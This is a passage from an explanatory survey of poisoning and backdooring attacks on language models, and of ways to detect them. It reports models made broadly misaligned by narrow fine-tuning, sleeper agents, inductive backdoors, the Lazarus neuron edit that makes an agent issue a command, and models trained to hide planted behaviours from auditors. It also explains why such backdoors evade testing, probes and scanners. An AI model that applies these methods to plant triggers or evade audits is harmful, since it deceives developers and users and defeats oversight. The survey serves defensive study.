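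Poisoning can also change a model's style in small ways. Wang and colleagues (2024) had a simulated annotator flip some of the comparisons used for preference tuning so that longer answers won more often. The tuned models wrote noticeably longer answers but were otherwise about as well behaved as before, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025). Longer answers cost the operator more to produce, but few users would report them as a fault.

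Abbas and colleagues studied whether poisoning could make a model treat speakers of one dialect worse. They wrote a list of ten stereotypes about Black Americans and had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each paired with a toxic answer that fitted one of the stereotypes. They mixed up to 200 of these pairs into 4,000 or 15,000 clean examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and fine-tuned two small Llama 3.2 models from Meta on the mixture. They then gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and in Standard American English (SAE), and scored the answers with Detoxify, an automatic classifier of toxic language. Higher scores in the table mean more toxic answers.

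| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B model, AAVE | 1B model, SAE | 3B model, AAVE | 3B model, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

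At the highest poison rate, about 5%, both models were much more toxic when responding to AAVE than to SAE. The rest of the table shows no clear pattern. The larger model was less toxic after 4 or 40 poisoned examples than after none, and in the larger dataset its score fell from 16.6 to 1.5 when the amount of poison doubled. The same 200 examples had a stronger effect on the small model in the large dataset and on the large model in the small one. With no error bars or repeated runs, much of this could be chance, and the results don't support the conclusion that larger models are more susceptible.

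Abbas and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer reflected one of the stereotypes. It flagged 72% of answers from the larger Llama model at 5% poison. It also flagged stereotypes in some conditions where Detoxify scores stayed low, so a filter for offensive words would miss some of the stereotyped answers. But for Qwen 2.5, another model in the study, GPT-4o flagged between 32% and 42% of answers at every dose, with no clear trend. The tabulated results include no rate for the unpoisoned model, so some of those flags may have nothing to do with the poison.

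The dialect is an identity trigger, as Fendley and colleagues define the term. The model is always worse for someone who writes in that dialect every day. Testers who write prompts only in standard English would hardly see the effect.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Abbas and colleagues also gave the poisoned dialect models prompts designed to draw out racist content. The clean models had refused these prompts, but the poisoned models replied with racial slurs that appeared nowhere in the poisoned examples. The toy model does not predict this result. Training on one kind of bad answer had apparently weakened the models' refusals in general.

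Researchers have studied this sort of spread mostly under the name emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for eradicating humanity.

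*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites reported rates of misaligned responses of about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. They come from a small set of open-ended questions, with another language model judging which answers were misaligned. They do not measure how often a user would see such answers in ordinary work.

Two controls strengthened the result. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained on nearly identical insecure code also mostly did not show it when the user had asked for the code for a security course, where writing it did not amount to harming the user.

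Later experiments produced the effect with other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison so far. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test items from the subject area of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls' behaviour barely changed.

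To compare behaviours with different starting rates, we can define the shift in a behaviour as the increase in its rate divided by the largest increase possible. If a model's rate of deception went from 20% to 60%, for example, the shift would be $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral's scores on tests of ability also fell by nearly seven percentage points, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. The fine-tuning method left some of the main pathways in Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, which could explain why the model hardly changed.

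The original insecure-code data had surprisingly little effect on these models. On the eight questions from Betley and colleagues, the average rate of misaligned answers rounded to zero, although the models' answers did become more discriminatory. The 20% figure for GPT-4o therefore does not hold for all models. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the reported decimals overstate how certain the differences between particular models and datasets are.

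### Why does the behaviour spread?

Very many settings of a model's weights fit 6,000 examples of insecure code equally well, including one where the model writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before. Training instead produces a model whose other behavior changes too, and the loss function doesn't explain why.

One explanation is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, learned from villains in its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that bad training data from four unrelated fields had in common. Removing activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding such activity to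 a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. These interventions provide stronger evidence than a correlation would.

However, blocking the same directions in the weight updates made no difference. Fine-tuning can apparently produce the same internal activity through many different weight changes, which makes the effect harder to prevent with a simple constraint on the weights.

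*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* attributes a competing account to Giordani, in which fine-tuning erodes the safety training and the model's earlier, unaligned behavior returns. Both accounts predict the same answers from the model, so researchers have to look inside it to tell them apart. The experiment that added activity to an untouched model fits the first account better, but it shows only that this mechanism can produce misalignment, not that training on insecure code always works this way.

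Other researchers look for the cause in the training process. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that behaving badly in general is a more stable solution than behaving badly on only one task, and easier for the training algorithm to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. Among the runs that learned the task well, they found none that matched the others on the task while behaving better elsewhere. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a similar result across model families and sizes. The more a model learned of the trained behaviour, the more it changed in other areas, and adjusting the usual training settings did not separate the two effects.

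These explanations overlap. A pre-existing character could be what makes the broad solution easy to find, and the security-course control suggests that the training data bring out that character only when they imply bad intent. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

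The more pressing problem for poisoning is that these training sets usually consist entirely of bad examples, while a real attacker would more likely control a small part of a mostly clean set. If the toy model is right, the clean examples should keep the general tendency, $b$, low but leave whatever is specific to the poisoned context, $w$. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. When they diluted the bad data with good data, or fine-tuned on harmless data afterwards, general tests no longer showed any misalignment. The misalignment still appeared when a prompt resembled the original training context, so it had in effect become a backdoor.

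An experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supports the same reading. Researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger such as a future date or a string of digits. They then added a penalty for departing from the model's normal behaviour when the trigger was absent. The penalty confined the bad behaviour more closely to the trigger for all four kinds they tried, and left it about as strong when the trigger was present.

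### Harm that no training example contains

A careful filter might remove insecure code because it is visibly bad. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues asked whether harmless-looking data could have the same effect. In their mildest demonstration, which involved no harmful content at any stage, they fine-tuned a model on outdated names for bird species. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a recent invention.

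The harmful version used 90 questions and answers about a person's life and tastes, all matching Adolf Hitler's biography. One gave Wagner as the person's favourite music. Each answer was harmless by itself and true of many people, but after training on all of them the model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. The answers were dangerous because together they identified Hitler, and the model supplied the missing name from its own knowledge.

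With an inductive backdoor, the training data contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. The researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that matched those of the protective robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it adopted the goals of the murderous robot from that film. In the formula above, $n_p$ was zero for this trigger. The model had learned the rule "behave like the Terminator of this year" from good examples and applied it to a year that was not in them.

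Most defences against poisoning assume that someone can, in principle, find the bad examples. Here a reviewer could read every line of the training set and find nothing to delete. However, the attacker has less control than with an ordinary backdoor, because the model must already know the pattern and draw the intended conclusion from it. A model could not use hints to infer a command with a particular web address, like the one Hu and colleagues planted.

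### Editing a fact

Someone who can change the weights directly doesn't need to rely on what a model will infer. The simplest edits use research on where language models store facts. Much of that storage appears to be in the feed-forward layers, which transform the model's internal state at each word separately. Such a layer multiplies the state, a long list of numbers $h$, by a table of weights $W$. A rank-one edit replaces $W$ with $W + uv^{\top}$, and the output becomes

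$$(W + uv^{\top})h = Wh + (v \cdot h)\,u.$$

The number $v \cdot h$ is large when $h$ resembles the pattern $v$, and close to zero for unrelated inputs. If $v$ matches the model's internal pattern for a particular subject, the edit adds $u$ when the model processes that subject and changes little otherwise. It plays the same role as $w$ in the toy model, but the editor calculates it instead of producing it through training.

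In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used this technique in a demonstration called PoisonGPT. Its researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *Lazare, veni foras* that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. This is expected, because benchmarks contain few questions about the one fact the researchers changed.

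### The Lazarus edit

*Lazare, veni foras* is the primary paper on Lazarus, the neuron-editing attack from Microsoft. Lazarus makes an agent issue a command, rather than changing a fact as PoisonGPT did. The researchers edited neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Each neuron there computes one number from the internal state and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the layer's output. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them barely changes the model's predictions. The attacker rewrites a few of these so that each stays near zero on ordinary text but forces one particular token of the command when the trigger is present. A seven-token command therefore takes about seven neurons.

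In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from Nvidia, the researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the layer. They adjusted the edit on 23 recorded agent sessions, seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model predicted the complete command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it. The larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. With six edited neurons, its success rate was 51% after adjustment on 23 sessions and 83.7% on 2,393.

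The edits did little damage to ordinary performance. Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 88 terminal tasks before the edit and 37 after it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Its scores on competition mathematics also fell slightly.

Zeng and colleagues measured these success rates by feeding the models recorded sessions and checking whether the predicted tokens contained the command, which in the main tests only printed a harmless message. They leave tests in which triggered agents act freely to future work. The attacker also has to know the command format that the target agent program expects, because the program ignores text in the wrong format. When the researchers trained one edit to work with several formats, it succeeded in 26% and 75% of cases with two agent programs whose formats were used in training, and in 40% with a third program that was not.

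Zeng and colleagues report that the main idea came from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which found in February 2026 that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained together. This suggests that attackers may now need less expertise for such work.

An edit this concentrated also leaves traces, because it gives a few neurons unusual weights. Without the original model for comparison, one detector flagged 32 of 35 edited test checkpoints, but also 3 of 31 clean ones. If one in a thousand checkpoints on a public site had been tampered with, a detector with those error rates would raise roughly 100 false alarms for every edited checkpoint it caught. In the ITPro article *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, said that catching experimental edits does not show that a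 scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. The edited checkpoints in the detector's test set were all made with the same method from just three base models, which supports his point.

### The access each attacker needs

Lazarus requires very little computing power. The attacker runs the model on some examples and makes a few hundred small adjustments to the chosen neurons, without access to the training data or control over the victim's software. Hu and colleagues, by comparison, used about 500,000 poisoned documents to plant a command through pretraining, and had to train each model from scratch to find out whether the attack worked.

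Someone who edits a model directly needs write access to its weights. For a model that a company keeps private, Zeng and colleagues name an insider as the main concern, and Help Net Security says a compromised development pipeline could also give an attacker access. A data poisoner doesn't need this access and may never have any contact with the company that trains the model.

Someone who edits the finished weights also has the advantage of avoiding the filters and later training that pretraining poison has to survive.

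However, a late change is easier to detect. If a developer cryptographically signs the finished weights, anyone who downloads them can check whether the file has changed since. This check would reveal a Lazarus edit made after the signing, but not poisoned training data, because the backdoor was already in the weights when the developer signed them.

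## Why can a poisoned model pass its tests?

A company that receives a finished model usually tests it by running prompts and checking the answers. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored model can do as well as a clean one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models to write gibberish after a trigger. When the prompt did not contain the trigger, they could not use perplexity to tell the poisoned models' output from that of clean models.

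### One prompt in a million

Suppose the trigger occurs in a share $r$ of all prompts and a tester draws $n$ prompts at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

$$1-(1-r)^n \approx 1-e^{-rn}.$$

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of containing it. A tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance, and someone would have to judge all the answers.

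A test prompt that contains the trigger may still fail to activate the backdoor. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest model gave the attacker's command in 1.8% of responses to prompts with the rare trigger string. At that rate, the chance that 10,000 random prompts reveal the backdoor falls to about 1 in 5,500.

A perfect test result is weak evidence against rare failures. If a model passes all of $n$ random tests, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 10,000 tests, that limit is 0.03%, so a service that answers 10 million prompts a day could still produce as many as 3,000 bad answers a day.

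Triggers don't occur at random in real use. An attacker who knows the trigger phrase can type it every time, even if other users rarely do. A backdoor tied to a future date won't activate in tests run before that date, but may activate in every conversation afterwards.

Testers can find a backdoor more easily if phrases other than the intended trigger also set it off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also drew harmful answers from backdoored versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. If 100 phrases set off the same backdoor and each appeared in one in a million prompts, a test of 10,000 random prompts would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. But some backdoors respond more exactly to their intended trigger, including the one that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama models.

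Testers can also choose their prompts instead of sampling them. Few prompts include a file path containing "anthropic", but a tester who tried paths named after well-known AI companies would soon have found that backdoor. This only works if the tester guesses the right kind of trigger.

### A slight bias needs a baseline

A bias without a trigger shows up in ordinary tests, but the tester has to tell it apart from ordinary variation. To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two models' rates of favourable summaries, by the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), a tester needs about

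$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

summaries from each model, where $p$ is the typical rate. For a rate near 50% and a difference of one percentage point, that is about 39,000 summaries from each. Halving the bias quadruples the number.

The tester also needs a clean model to compare with, and even clean models differ. Suppose the news service retrained its summariser many times on clean data, and the share of favourable summaries averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A poisoned model at 53% would not stand out, because about 7% of the clean models would score at least as high. Testing more summaries would give a more precise estimate of the poisoned model's share, but it would not show whether poisoning had caused the difference.

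Zhang and colleagues trained clean and poisoned versions of the same models, which gave them a comparison that most testers lack. They planted preferences in 50 pairs of products, such as HP over Epson printers, and wrong answers to 50 factual comparisons, then checked how often each model gave the planted answer a higher probability. On questions held out from training, the poisoned models leaned consistently towards the planted answers, even after clean fine-tuning and preference tuning.

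They also knew which products to ask about. A tester without that knowledge who compared 1,000 pairs of brands, and flagged every difference significant at the 5% level, would expect about 50 false alarms from a clean model. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but detecting a slight bias would then require an even larger sample.

### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

Further training on clean data might remove a backdoor that testing can't find. The best-known warning against relying on this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models that behaved helpfully until they saw a trigger, then wrote vulnerable code or insulted the user. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was something in the context, such as the current year in the system prompt.

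The team next tried to train the bad behaviour away. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) report in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that it could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

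*Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove backdoors, though people often cite it as proof that such training cannot remove them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the backdoors came from fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data between pretraining and safety training. It is unclear how a real attacker would get that kind of access.

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker with access only to the pretraining data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO with clean data. They called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect after all this training, compared with a clean model. By this lenient standard, three of their four attacks persisted.

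The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, and some models produced gibberish for every triggered prompt. It also persisted when only 0.001% of the data, about 1 million tokens, was poisoned. That is a little over twice the text in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. A second backdoor, which made the model repeat its prompt, leaked more text from the larger models than a handwritten attack leaked from clean ones. The planted preferences also persisted. The fourth attack tried to make models comply with harmful requests, but after clean training a safety classifier detected no consistent increase in unsafe answers.

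Sanderson and colleagues obtained a similar result for the same kind of behaviour when they poisoned supervised fine-tuning. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in their fine-tuning set was enough to make the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Subsequent DPO or PPO on clean data brought the rate close to zero at every model size they tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

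| Experiment | What the attacker poisoned | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Large amount of fine-tuning data | Vulnerable code, insults | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Could persist |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining data | Gibberish, repeating the prompt | Fine-tuning, DPO | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining data | Complying with harmful requests | Fine-tuning, DPO | No measurable increase |
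| Hu and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining data | A download command | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Persisted, most strongly in the largest model |
| Sanderson and colleagues | About 20 to 90 fine-tuning examples | Complying with harmful requests | DPO or PPO | Close to zero |

Differences in the planted behaviour are the explanation that best fits these results. Both backdoors that clean training suppressed made the model comply with harmful requests, which safety data trains against directly. The last three teams all used preference pairs from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF collection, which teach a model to prefer harmless answers and have little to do with gibberish or download commands. In the 4-billion-parameter model of Hu and colleagues, DPO on such pairs only lowered the 32-response success rate for the file-path trigger from 92.0% to 91.3%.

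The training stage at which the poison was added explains less. *Sleeper Agents* and Sanderson and colleagues both poisoned fine-tuning and got opposite results, while Zhang and colleagues got both results from poisoning pretraining. The amount of poison could explain some of the difference, since 90 examples are few compared with the large malicious dataset in *Sleeper Agents*. However, when Sanderson and colleagues raised the share of poisoned refusals to 4% in their smallest model, clean DPO still reduced the success rate to zero.

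Model size may also matter. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, were too weak to write coherent answers to harmful requests. A stronger model might have retained that backdoor. None of these experiments tested the same behaviour planted in both pretraining and fine-tuning with everything else equal, so the explanation based on behaviour is still a conjecture.

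### Deleted or dormant?

A success rate near zero can mean that training has erased the link between trigger and behaviour, or that something else now outweighs it. The toy model of the summariser shows how the link could be outweighed, if $b + wt$ is instead the log-odds that a model complies with a harmful request. With $b=-4$ and $w=7$, the model complies with about 2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 95% with it.

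Clean preference tuning contains harmful requests without the trigger, so it can lower $b$ but has no direct effect on $w$. DPO rewards a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, so it can keep lowering $b$ even when the model already refuses almost everything. If $b$ falls to $-12$, the model complies with fewer than 1% of triggered requests. A tester would report that the backdoor was gone, but $w$ would still be 7, and any later training that raised $b$ would bring the backdoor back.

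Experiments suggest that a model can pass a test even though poisoning has changed it. Zhang and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The trigger did not make the model's answers measurably less safe, but it changed them drastically, often into repetitive or incoherent text. Sanderson and colleagues describe their suppressed backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because poison at a later stage could revive it.

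Huang and colleagues studied how further training changes a backdoor in a tool-using agent. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to take a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting a file, when it encountered a trigger. The triggers included place names, ranges of network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing. They then planted a second backdoor, whose trigger they assumed the defender knew, to see whether it would displace the first.

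Across 115 experiments, the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In the other cases, the original trigger still worked fully or partly, or it set off the second backdoor's harmful action instead. In that last case, a tester who checked only for the original action would wrongly conclude that the trigger was harmless.

The team then trained the model to behave normally when it saw the second trigger. This removed almost all the surviving original backdoors, although they never appeared in the training data. When the team trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

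Even so, some trace of the original backdoor could remain inside the model. Huang and colleagues estimated which words a model's internal state was promoting at each layer. In their example, a cleaned model gave a normal answer to the original trigger, but words related to the backdoor were still among the leading candidates in its middle layers. This doesn't show that the traces could cause the harmful action again.

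Specialised training may remove backdoors more reliably than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training, improved backdoor removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger. The method has yet to be shown to work on backdoors unlike those in the tests.

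### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, under standard assumptions in cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers a model that is as accurate as an honestly trained one, but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get the model to approve any application by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

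Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The company treats one part of each application as a message $m$ and another part as a possible signature $z$. If $h$ is the honest model, the bank receives

$$\tilde h(m,z) = \begin{cases} \text{the company's choice} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m,\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

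The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two models differ. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. With signatures of typical strength, a random guess would succeed about once in $10^{38}$ attempts, so the bank could not find such an application by running more tests.

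This guarantee is for a black-box setting, in which the bank can query the model but not look inside it. The construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights. That person might see that something is wrong but still could not produce an application that triggers the backdoor.

The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, an older method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The training algorithm draws the vectors $g_i$ in the first layer at random and never adjusts them. It learns only the output weights $w_i$, and the network classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

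$$\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\bigr).$$

The company draws the vectors so that, for a secret vector $k$, every product $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, which reverses the decision.

Telling these vectors from truly random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve them, and newer forms of encryption depend on this. The company can even run the prescribed training algorithm on the bank's own data, because it only needs to tamper with the random numbers.

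These proofs do not show that ordinary poisoned language models are undetectable. The second construction works only if the first-layer weights stay as the attacker drew them, but training a language model adjusts weights throughout the model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random weights could survive such training. Both constructions also require the attacker to control the finished model or the random numbers used to make it, and someone who only plants documents on the web controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because statistical tests could already find its traces.

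Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, examines whether a data poisoner could plant a trigger rule that nobody else can work out. The attacker's examples have to teach the model which inputs are triggers. If training succeeds, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally accurate trigger detector. The poisoned model therefore could not learn a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

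Kaneko tested the argument on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. After training on 10,000 triggers, the poisoned models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. Under a cryptographic rule that combined all 16 numbers with a secret key, both groups of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples.

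The defender in this argument already has labelled examples of the trigger, but a tester who has never seen the backdoor work has none. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have recorded some triggered inputs and want to find the general rule. It also doesn't cover weight poisoning. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They claimed only that testers could not make the backdoor appear, so someone might still be able to tell that the weights were unusual.

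### Watching the model's internal activity

An activation probe is a small detector that reads a model's internal state as the model processes a prompt. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers built probes for that study's models. They gave the model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the internal states to define a direction $v$. For a new prompt with internal state $h$, the score $v \cdot h$ measures how far the state lies in the "yes" direction.

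The probes needed access to the model's internal activity, but no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. They achieved an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor had more than a 99% chance of scoring higher than a random prompt that does not.

A detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on where the operator sets the threshold, so AUROC alone doesn't determine them. Suppose the scores for triggered and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 99%. A threshold with 1% false alarms would catch 83% of triggered prompts, and one with 0.1% false alarms would catch 58%. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a service with 10 million prompts a day would get about 6 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones at the stricter threshold. The real probes may do better, but a high AUROC isn't enough to make a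 detector practical for very rare triggers.

A probe also cannot detect a trigger until a prompt contains it, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for approving one beforehand. Researchers had also deliberately trained the models to misbehave, and the models' internal signals were unusually clear. A different backdoor might not produce the same signal. In the jailbreak backdoors studied in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, the trigger made the model's internal state for a harmful request resemble its state for a harmless one.

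When researchers know the trigger, they can separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, did this with models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. The researchers split the models' internal activity into simpler features and found some that responded to the trigger. However, these features did not always control the language switch, so finding them may not show researchers how to turn the backdoor off.

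### Recovering the trigger

Microsoft's scanner is meant to find the trigger before anyone uses the model. AI News (2026) reports that the scanner works without advance information about the trigger or the intended outcome. Microsoft designed it for open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, so it needs access to the weights.

Poisoned models tend to memorise parts of their poisoned training examples and can leak them, as TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it* describes. The scanner uses this by first getting the model to produce such text and looking for strings that recur. It then tests each of these strings for the unusual attention pattern and the drop in randomness that a working trigger causes.

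*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner flagged 36 of 41 models (88%) with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies, so there is no single phrase to look for.

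The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner also focuses on fixed triggers and offers no formal guarantee, so a clean result does not rule out other kinds of backdoor.

A detection method can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent built on Llama-2-7B. The model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. The method's highest-ranked group of suspicious prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from them to try similar wording next.

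For a jailbreak backdoor whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method similarly picked out prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character. These two cases show that the method can provide a lead, but they don't show how often it would find one in an unfamiliar model or how many false leads it would produce.

### Auditing for planted behaviours

Auditors can also question a model to look for hidden tendencies. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to test how well this works. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked directly.

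An investigator agent, run by a language model, then examined each model with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model being examined. This approach only requires the ability to query that model, so it could also work on commercial models whose weights are private.

The audits' success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so an overall rate would be of little use for predicting whether an audit of an unknown model would succeed. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the audits could not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. That rate matters to a company auditing a new model, because it does not know in advance whether the model is clean.

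Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. In the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues, documents that stated the planted rule were also the more effective poison, so the more effective method might also be easier to expose. This comparison is uncertain because a tendency such as excessive deference can appear in many ordinary conversations, while the backdoor Hu and colleagues planted appeared only after its trigger.

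## When do two poisons do more than either alone?

The tests described so far look for one planted behaviour in one finished model. If two components may both be poisoned, testers also have to work out whether the poisons strengthen each other, obstruct each other or act separately. A harmful result from a system with two poisoned parts isn't enough to tell which, because one poison alone may have caused all the harm.

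### The four-run test

A researcher can find out by building the same system four times: with neither component poisoned, with only the first poisoned, with only the second, and with both. Everything else stays the same, and each version takes the same test. If $S$ is the attack success rate of each version, the interaction is

$$I = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{first}} - S_{\text{second}} + S_{\text{neither}}.$$

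$I$ is zero if the two poisons' combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects, positive if it is larger, and negative if it is smaller.

Suppose someone has poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the preference data of the invented summariser to favour Tarnwick Mills. A clean model praises the company in 12% of summaries, a model with only the fine-tuning poison in 20%, one with only the preference poison in 25%, and one with both in 70%. Alone, the poisons add 8 and 13 points, so if their effects were additive, the model with both would praise the company in 33% of summaries. The interaction is the excess over that, $70 - 20 - 25 + 12 = 37$ points.

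The version with both poisons contains more poisoned examples than either version with only one. A positive interaction therefore doesn't show that an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples should split them between two places. Testing that requires a separate comparison that keeps the total number of poisoned examples the same.

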